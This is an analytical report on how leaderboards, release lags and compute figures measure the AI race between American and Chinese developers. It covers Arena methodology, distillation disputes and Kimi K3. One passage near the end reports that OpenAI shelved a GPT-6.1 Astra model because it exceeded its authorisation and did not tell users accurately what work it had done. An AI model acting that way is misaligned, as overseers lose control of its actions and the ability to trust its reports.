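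New releases contributed as well. Anthropic and OpenAI brought out stronger models in the autumn, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But Artificial Analysis's other index, the fixed-scale one that Raschka uses for his lags, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 points and Fable 5.2 368 in early December, a gap of only 8%. The models and the testing firm are the same, so the difference between 8% and 28% can't come from new releases. (It isn't clear that a percentage means much on that scale either, which is a further reason not to quote one.)

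The effect of changes in method is easiest to see in a model that didn't change. On 17 August, the blogger Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 52 on the Intelligence Index. The leader that summer, Claude Opus 5, scored 61 according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported a score of 20 for the same Qwen model. Its gap to the leader had grown from 9 points to 45, and its 32-point fall must have come almost entirely from changes to the index.

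Artificial Analysis replaced two of its tests in September and had moved to version 5.0 by 1 November, when Raschka (2026) added the new scores to his online gallery of models. He rightly keeps a separate record for each version. According to VentureBeat, an earlier revision cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below because leading models had mastered the old tests.

The best Chinese model does much worse than Anthropic's on the new tests, which are harder and probably closer to the work that companies will pay for. But the gap grew from 3% to 28% mostly because the two figures come from different tests, so the increase is poor evidence that Chinese developers fell behind between October and November.

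### What first place is worth

Ranks don't show the size of the gap, which makes them even easier to misread. Stanford HAI notes that the top 15 models on Arena were within about 46 points of one another in early 2026, and that many had overlapping confidence intervals. If we count only votes between two models and ignore ties, the formula implies that a 39-point gap exceeds the usual 95% margin of error after roughly 300 votes. Anthropic's 8-point lead over xAI would need more than 7,000.

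The top 15 models came from only five companies. Anthropic had five entries, Google four, xAI three, OpenAI two and ByteDance one. Some entries were the same model with different settings, such as Claude Opus 4.5 with and without extra reasoning time. A company with one excellent model can drop several places because a rival has listed more versions of its model. The presence of only one Chinese model in the top 15 also partly reflects how many models each company enters.

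Huang and colleagues looked for the fewest votes Arena would have to drop to change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and recalculates all the ratings to check that the order has changed. In a dataset of 57,477 votes from the GPT-4 era, removing two votes changed the leader. In those two votes, the second-placed model had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such results have a large effect because the rating formula gives them a very low probability, so the ratings must move further to fit them.

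This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the top model. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Both were also versions of GPT-4, so swapping them would not have changed which company led. Professional basketball rankings are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changes the top team. The model ranking was much more stable on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing first place there required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

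Deliberate manipulation is a more practical worry. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues, who found that adding a few hundred rigged votes to about 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

The best-known criticism of Arena is that companies can test several private versions of a model before release and publish only the best one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* after examining about two million Arena votes. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10 private models on the site between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, as they acknowledge.

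When a company tests several versions of a model on Arena and chooses the one with the highest score, its rating rises for two reasons. Part of any measured rating is luck, so the highest of several will usually be a lucky one. The versions may also really differ in how much Arena's voters like them, in which case the company chooses the one they like best.

To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One got 1,069 points and the other 1,052, with four other developers' models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which got 1,097 and 1,059. That 38-point gap is almost exactly the same as the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's best model a year later, though the experiment's margins of error were over 20 points and the two versions' ranges overlap slightly.

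Arena replied that the two identical copies' scores were consistent because their confidence intervals overlapped. It also objected to a simulation in the paper because the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, which Singh and colleagues chose. This objection is right, and the paper also reports the gain inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

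Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of this size. With 3,000 votes, a rating is typically off by about 6 points, and the highest rating among 50 identical copies should exceed their true rating by a little over twice that.

But new votes remove only the luck. They don't remove the advantage a company gets from picking the version that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a good thing, because a benchmark should help developers find their best models. Willison had already complained that Arena's first response didn't address how letting companies hide their worse scores encourages them to tune models for the leaderboard. The advantage is a distortion for someone who uses the rating to measure general capability, but not for someone who wants to know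 which chatbot people prefer.

Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. In their experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related test. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

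If large closed developers test more versions and get more data, Arena will tend to exaggerate their lead over smaller and open-weight rivals. Arena says that every developer may test as many versions as it has capacity for, and that it helped Cohere test more models than OpenAI or xAI in early 2025. It also promised that when a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 new votes. Heavy testing doesn't guarantee a high rank, since Meta was last among the ten companies in the table above. But an advantage of ten or twenty points could determine the order of the top four.

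### How often first place changes hands

Besides the leader's margin, a leaderboard can show turnover, or how long each model stays in first place. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for nearly as long. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median stay was about seven weeks.

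The seven-week figure shows that no released model has had the lead to itself for long. It is weaker evidence against concentration than it looks, because it applies to models rather than companies. When OpenAI replaces its own leading model with a better one, OpenAI keeps the lead.

The best estimates in Epoch AI's table allow a rough reconstruction of the last ten months. The result depends on whether one includes OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which the table lists as separate models:

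| Date of release | Leader, with Pro versions | Leader, without them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
| 16 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
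| 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |

When Pro versions are included, the leading model changed six times but the leading company changed only twice, and OpenAI led for all but 23 days of the period. Without them, the lead passed between companies five times. One of those five changes rests on a difference of 0.09 ECI points between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, although the 90% interval for each model is about 10 points wide. The same data can therefore support an account of one dominant company or of intense competition among three.

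Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leading laboratory since GPT-4. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leading model over a shorter period, so companies must keep the lead for considerably longer than seven weeks on average.

Turnover also depends on how often companies release models. Suppose three equally good developers each release a model every six months, with their releases staggered two months apart, and each release is the best so far. First place changes every two months. If all three start releasing smaller updates every three months, it changes every month, although no developer has become better at catching up. The Decoder notes that recent capability gains have come faster but been smaller, which fits this example. It also notes that GPT-4 was an outlier when it was released, so its year in front may be a poor baseline for judging how much competition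 has increased.

Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing speeds up turnover on Arena. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took first place on the 21st. A week is too short to develop a new model, so Google had probably been testing several versions at once.

A more useful measure of turnover would count changes of company, ignore those within the margin of error, and record how many different companies have ever led. The number of different leaders matters most for concentration, because a few established firms could trade first place every month while no other firm came close. According to Epoch AI, every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Frequent changes of leader among those firms give their customers some protection, because they make it harder for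 any one firm to rely on having the best model. But they don't make it easier for a newcomer to pay for a frontier training run, and the US government still has authority over whichever company leads.

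## Chinese open-weight models as a test of the measures

Chinese companies have been the main challengers to the American leaders since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and most of their best models have been open-weight. Several of their releases led commentators to announce within days that the American lead was nearly gone. Better evidence tended to arrive weeks or months later, so these releases are a good test of how far to trust a developer count, an estimated lag or a leaderboard when a model first comes out.

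### From DeepSeek-R1 to GLM-5.2

The three measures gave very different results for R1. It came out about four months after the first closed model at its level and was soon only 5 points behind the leader on Arena. But DeepSeek had used too little compute to appear in any count of frontier developers.

The near-tie didn't last. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks. The gap depended heavily on the type of task. GPT-5 scored 90% and V3.1 scored 89% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but they scored 74% and 40% on a set of hacking challenges.

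R1 had a more lasting effect on use and on other Chinese companies. Downloads of DeepSeek's models grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese laboratories began publishing their models' weights after R1, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models.

By November 2025, DeepSeek no longer had the best Chinese model. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on the 6th, and CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model so far, though only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. It scored 56% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs. Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May, scored 67%, so K2 Thinking was more than five months behind on that test. On one mathematics test it was slightly ahead of GPT-5, which was three months old. China had more strong AI developers than before, but its best model wasn't much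 closer to the American ones on these tests.

Publishing the weights also didn't guarantee that many people would use them. A month after its release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as R1 had at the same point.

The next three big releases had similarly uneven results:

| Model | Release | A result near the frontier | A result far from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 93% in mathematics (GPT-5: 92%) | 40% on hacking challenges (GPT-5: 74%) |
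| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 96% in mathematics (GPT-5.5: 99%) | 44% on PortBench (GPT-5.5: 78%) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 98% in mathematics (GPT-5.5: 99%) | 42% on PortBench (GPT-5.5: 78%) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | First on Arena for front-end coding | 32% on ExploitBench (leading American models: 76%) |

The mathematics scores all come from one 58-question test. Each question is worth 1.7 percentage points, so luck could easily explain the small differences in the third column. The weaker results are on tasks that require a model to work through many steps, write code and recover from its mistakes, and a reader who looked at only one of the two columns would have misjudged all four models.

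V4 compared better with American models on price than on capability. In September 2025, an American model could do about as well as V3.1 at a 35% lower average cost. By April 2026, CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. For customers who don't need the best model, V4 was therefore a stronger competitor than its eight-month lag suggests.

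Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The company placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) disputes this, because the model did significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Two months earlier, the same institute had put V4 about eight months behind. That is a small sign of catching up from an evaluator whose critics accuse it of favouring American models. (CAISI even used a prompt from Zhipu for the mathematics tests, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower.)

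### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open-weight models ever. K3 took first place on Arena's front-end coding test. In Arena's general text ranking, it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and was ahead of the standard version of Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Fable 5 and Sol.

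Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) reports that shares in chip companies fell around the world in response to K3, and that people compared the reaction to the "DeepSeek moment" of 2025. Axios was also enthusiastic, but cautioned that K3 had been available for only hours and noted that it cost roughly $12 per million tokens, closer to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models than to the steeply discounted prices of Moonshot's earlier releases.

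By mid-September, K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* attributes the fall to newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (Musk's xAI). Artificial Analysis had also replaced two of its tests that month, which may have contributed. The fall is smaller if we count companies instead of models. If those four companies made all eight models ahead of K3, Moonshot fell from third to fifth among developers.

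It is unclear whether K3 would add to a count of models above 10^26 FLOP. The usual formula for training compute uses the number of parameters active for each token, but 2.8 trillion is the total. If 5% of them were active and Moonshot trained on 30 trillion tokens (both figures are invented), training would have taken about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold but well below the American one.

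The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, published a week after the launch, was much less favorable than the leaderboards. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 never reached the most serious level, full control of the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

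In AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

These results are preliminary. The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report, so a difference of a few points between reports means little, but a 44-point gap is too large to dismiss as that kind of variation.

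The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. This is the right choice for finding out who has built the more capable model, but the gap in what an ordinary customer could do with each model is probably smaller, since K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

### How distillation can shorten a lag

A short lag is less impressive if the follower depends on the leader's models to keep up. Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most disputed form of this dependence. It can bring a follower close to the leader without enabling it to overtake.

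A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that the leader's effective compute, meaning its training compute adjusted for better methods, grows tenfold every year. A follower uses equally good methods but has only a tenth of the compute. Distillation lets it reach any level that the leader's available models have already reached with a fifth of the compute it would otherwise need. Then

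lag in years = log₁₀(compute gap ÷ saving from distillation) = log₁₀(10 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.3

or about 3.6 months. Without distillation, the lag would be log₁₀(10), which is a full year.

The follower in this example would need only twice its present compute to draw level. But the saving disappears when it tries to go further, because no stronger model exists for it to learn from. To move ahead, it would need more than ten times its present compute, or better methods than the leader's. The lag of 3.6 months therefore makes the follower look much closer to taking the lead than it is. (It isn't worthless as a starting point, though. Epoch AI points out that catching up makes it easier to overtake later if the follower does find a better method.)

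Distillation can also help more on some benchmarks than on others. DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on R1's outputs. It scored 93% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97%, but only 49% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against R1's 72%. Its measured lag behind R1 would therefore have been much shorter in mathematics than in science.

A company doesn't need much data to distil a model. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, or about 0.03% of the 15 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation mainly replaces part of post-training, so a follower still has to pre-train a model first. Epoch AI also thinks distillation can't fully explain how followers' models learned to reason, because a model usually needs a great deal of its own trial and error to reason well.

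### The evidence and the denials

Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. A second report in September named at least seven companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the number of exchanges with Claude that it attributes to several of them:

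| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named, no figure here |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million (June and July) |

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. They said these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI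 models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Some evidence comes from outside the American companies and government. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models were learning from American models' answers, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

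On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, made a more specific accusation about K3. He said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model and had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's GB300 chips, probably for training. American rules forbid selling these chips to China. Exame noted that he didn't publish any evidence.

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. After the September reports, China's commerce ministry said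 the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Beijing has also said that many AI companies use distillation, which is true but doesn't address the charge that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to do it.

Kratsios's claim about Fable looks doubtful as a main explanation for K3, because Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who says Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May. That account seems to be unconfirmed, but even if it is wrong, Fable could have affected only the last few weeks of training.

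Anthropic's own September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also gives his claim little support. It says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models. That case may well be Zhipu's, since Infobae reports that Zhipu tried Fable, then gave up on it and used Opus 4.6 instead. Most of the Moonshot requests that Infobae describes went to Opus models. So it is more plausible that Moonshot learned from older Claude models than that it copied Fable.

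Anthropic is in a good position to count suspicious exchanges, but it can't see how much they improved the Chinese companies' models. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. It argued in its February report that distillation strengthens the case for those controls.

The exchange counts suggest that distillation doesn't fully explain why some Chinese models are better than others. Alibaba accounts for about four fifths of the September exchanges in the table, yet Moonshot had the best Chinese model that summer. In February, Anthropic attributed almost 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, but two months later CAISI considered DeepSeek's V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. If copying Claude were the main thing that separated good Chinese models from mediocre ones, we'd expect developers with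 more exchanges to tend to have better models. This is only weak evidence, since a small set of well-chosen answers could improve a model more than a large set, and Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did so much worse in cyber tasks than in others. Anthropic's public models refuse advanced requests for help with attacks, so anyone training on their answers would get few examples of such help. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well. Anthropic accuses its developer, Zhipu, of distillation too, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier in cyber capability and one from six months earlier overall. Moonshot may instead have put more effort into ordinary programming.

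Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of forwarding about 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Nobody has shown that this affected a benchmark or an Arena vote, but if the accusation is true, testers who use a developer's own service can't be certain which model is answering them. Tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's tests of V4 and GLM-5.2, avoid this problem.

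### Other ways to catch up

Followers can also catch up through good research of their own. DeepSeek invented MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, and GRPO, a way to train a model by trial and error with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a very speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. A shortage of compute may encourage this kind of work, because a developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

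Talent is a less convincing explanation for Chinese laboratories catching up. China has many excellent researchers, which helps explain why it has several strong laboratories. But OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Knowing that something is possible also helps other developers achieve it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners began to break once one had done so. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

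Copying explains part of a short lag, even though the leaders can copy methods too, as Epoch AI argues. A follower that knows which approach works can avoid many failed experiments.

Catching up in this way also depends on the leader, but an American company can't stop it by closing accounts. Once OpenAI had released o1, other developers knew that training a model to reason was worth the effort. They can, however, be cut off from Claude's answers or rented Nvidia chips.

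### Tighter access to chips and outputs

By late November 2026, both kinds of access had reportedly become harder. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, says that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but hadn't, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. It says Moonshot had also slowed down, and had switched to distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become so difficult to use.

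The other change was a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for overseas data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad and couldn't replace it inside China, according to the same story. If it lost all overseas access, it expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

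Almost all of this comes from unnamed Reuters sources. Two people said that GLM-5.5 was late, but only one blamed the safeguards. One person gave the estimates for Moonshot's schedule, and another described its search for computing power in Europe. Zhipu and Moonshot didn't respond to Reuters. Other outlets repeat these claims but don't independently confirm them. The rule is public, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their efforts to stop distillation, but the effect on Chinese developers is much less certain.

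The chip rule also came too late to explain any gap measured in November, because developers had trained the models on sale that month before the rule existed. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), data-centre operators that already served Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Some companies may have acted early. Moonshot, for example, reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. But the nine-month gap in Tom's Hardware was only a projection, and Raschka's measured lag was still about three months in early December.

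Safeguards against distillation could have had an effect sooner. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that these safeguards affect post-training and so are likely to delay smaller updates first, while limits on rented chips affect the big pre-training runs behind flagship models. The releases of 2026 don't fit his prediction about smaller updates very well. The flagship was late, but Zhipu still released two smaller updates, GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 in late November, and Moonshot published the weights of another, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November.

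Earlier attempts to cut off access also had limited success. According to ASIS International, a congressional report from April 2026 found that American laboratories had tightened their controls after DeepSeek's distillation, but that Chinese users got around them through resellers and other intermediaries. The number of exchanges Anthropic reported rose steeply afterwards, though Anthropic may also have become better at detecting them.

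If the new restrictions work, a backward-looking lag could lengthen quickly. If no better open-weight model appeared before 1 July 2027, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 64 days at release to 303 days. That is close to a worst case, because Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and every other open-weight developer would also have to release nothing better by then.

The Chinese developers aren't equally exposed. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its Ascend chips. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the level of the leading Western developers.

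Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. He thinks the real test will be how well models perform when Chinese companies train them entirely on Chinese chips. This test seems a very useful addition to the usual measure of lag. If two developers are both three months behind, the one that trains on its own country's chips and generates its own data is much more likely to still be three months behind a year later.

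### More users without more developers

Restrictions on chips and outputs can delay the next Chinese model, but they can't remove those already public. Anyone who has downloaded K3 can keep using it even if Moonshot never trains another model. The Korea Times quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society as saying that Washington has spent years controlling the inputs to frontier AI and is only now discovering that it may have to think about the outputs too. She adds that Chinese companies can learn from American systems and release capable open-weight models that spread around the world.

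Running a model this large still takes a lot of hardware. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. At half a byte per parameter, they need 18. Either number is far too many for a household but manageable for a medium-sized company, and far below the new rule's threshold of about 750 H100s. The rule therefore limits who can train a successor to K3 much more than it limits who can run a copy of K3.

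This affects some kinds of concentration more than others. Before K3, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack, so a few companies could decide who could use that capability and withdraw it from anyone who misused it. Nobody could do either once Moonshot published K3's weights, so control over access to that level of capability became much less concentrated.

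The number of frontier developers had not changed. A thousand companies could run K3 even if none of them could train it from scratch, let alone train its successor. They could train it further for their own purposes, but they would still have to wait for Moonshot or one of its few rivals to release a better base model.

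## What the three measures leave out

A release like Kimi K3 can spread power without changing the number of frontier developers. Power can also become more concentrated without any change in the developer count, the published lag or the Arena ratings, for example if a developer keeps its best model for itself or buys chips faster than its rivals.

### Unreleased and restricted models

Outsiders can assess the frontier only by testing the best models available to them, and a lag calculated from release dates does not include the time a developer had its model before releasing it.

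Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's internal systems. In testing, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a few partners for cyber defence, and announced this on 7 April. The public got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using some version of Mythos Preview for 105 days, 42 of them before the announcement.

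CAISI included Mythos Preview in its comparison with GLM-5.2, so the results give some idea of how much a restricted model can add to a gap. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and Mythos Preview scored 57%. GPT-5.5 was the best of the publicly released American models in the comparison, so including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap on this test. It adds only 2 points on PortBench, the private programming test, and nothing on the hacking challenges, where GPT-5.5 did better.

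To see how a delay distorts the lag, suppose that the leader finishes a model on 1 January, uses it internally for two months and releases it on 1 March. A follower finishes an equally good model on 1 July and releases it the same day. Going by release dates, the follower is four months behind, but the leader has had the capability for six months. In general,

lag between completions = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

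If the follower had also finished its model two months before releasing it, the delays would cancel out and four months would be correct.

A change in the delay can also produce a false trend. Suppose the follower always finishes six months after the leader and releases its models at once, while the leader extends its internal use from two months to four. The published lag then falls from four months to two, although the follower is still six months behind. This could easily happen, since a developer that finds dangerous capabilities in its models has good reason to wait longer before selling them. Waiting may also lengthen the real lag while it shortens the published one, because followers can't distil a model until it is released.

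As scaling01 points out, Mythos Preview doesn't affect Kimi K3's backward-looking lag because K3 didn't come close to matching it. It does affect the forward-looking lag, which on Moonshot's trend is 8.6 months counted from 7 April, or 9.9 months counted from 24 February. Scaling01 used the April date because the February version may not have been as good as the final one, and because other companies don't publish when their staff first used a model. The April date is better for comparing developers, but the longer figure is closer to how long Anthropic would have had some version of the model before Moonshot matched it.

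Scaling01 also argues that K3 seemed to have caught up in July only because American laboratories were holding back their best models, partly because they were unsure about the law. On this account, Anthropic and OpenAI had probably finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 by then. Both models came out in September, which fits the argument but doesn't prove they were ready in July.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has access to his own company's unreleased models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in May he estimated China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. That is longer than UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models, which is based on models that open-weight models had already matched. Anthropic benefits if people believe the lead is large, so his estimate is only weak evidence of a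 hidden lead.

A developer can also restrict some of a released model's capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. But Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI built the released model to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic similarly offers one model in two forms. It blocks high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity in Fable 5, which anyone can buy, and lifts the relevant blocks in Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners can use.

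If testers use an ordinary account and count refusals as failures, they will underestimate how far a model with safeguards is ahead of an open-weight rival. CAISI avoided this in its capability tests by switching the safeguards off. Someone worried about concentration needs results with the safeguards both on and off, because the difference is capability that the developer controls and can give to whomever it chooses.

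Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November. A shelved model isn't necessarily a secret advantage, since a model that exceeds its authorisation is also risky for its developer. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Any internal lead it had probably shrank during the pause.

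Followers also hold models back. According to one unconfirmed account, Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, two or three months before announcing it. That would be longer than the 42 days Anthropic kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself. Epoch AI has also noticed Alibaba moving towards closed releases. If Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, the open-weight lag would make China look further behind than it was.

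These delays partly cancel out, so adding the leader's whole head start to the published lag would overstate the lead. Scaling01 thinks American laboratories test their models for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to their lead. A correction of roughly that size seems reasonable for general capability, though nobody has the completion dates needed to check it. In cyber tasks, where the leaders restrict their models most, published lags probably understate the lead by more.

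### Who uses the chips

scaling01 notes that in an all-out contest, it would matter whether a country had a million of the newest chips or only older ones, because chips determine how many copies of a model the country can run and how fast those copies work.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate the computing power available to the five largest American developers, whoever owns the chips. Epoch AI measures this power in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two.

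OpenAI's computing capacity is fairly easy to estimate because the company has published its data-centre capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips follow the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, and uses each type's power consumption to convert gigawatts into chips. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, gives 1.64 million.

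The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The main source is a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which puts Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look small, but the figure could also be too high, because Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have been lower because it added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

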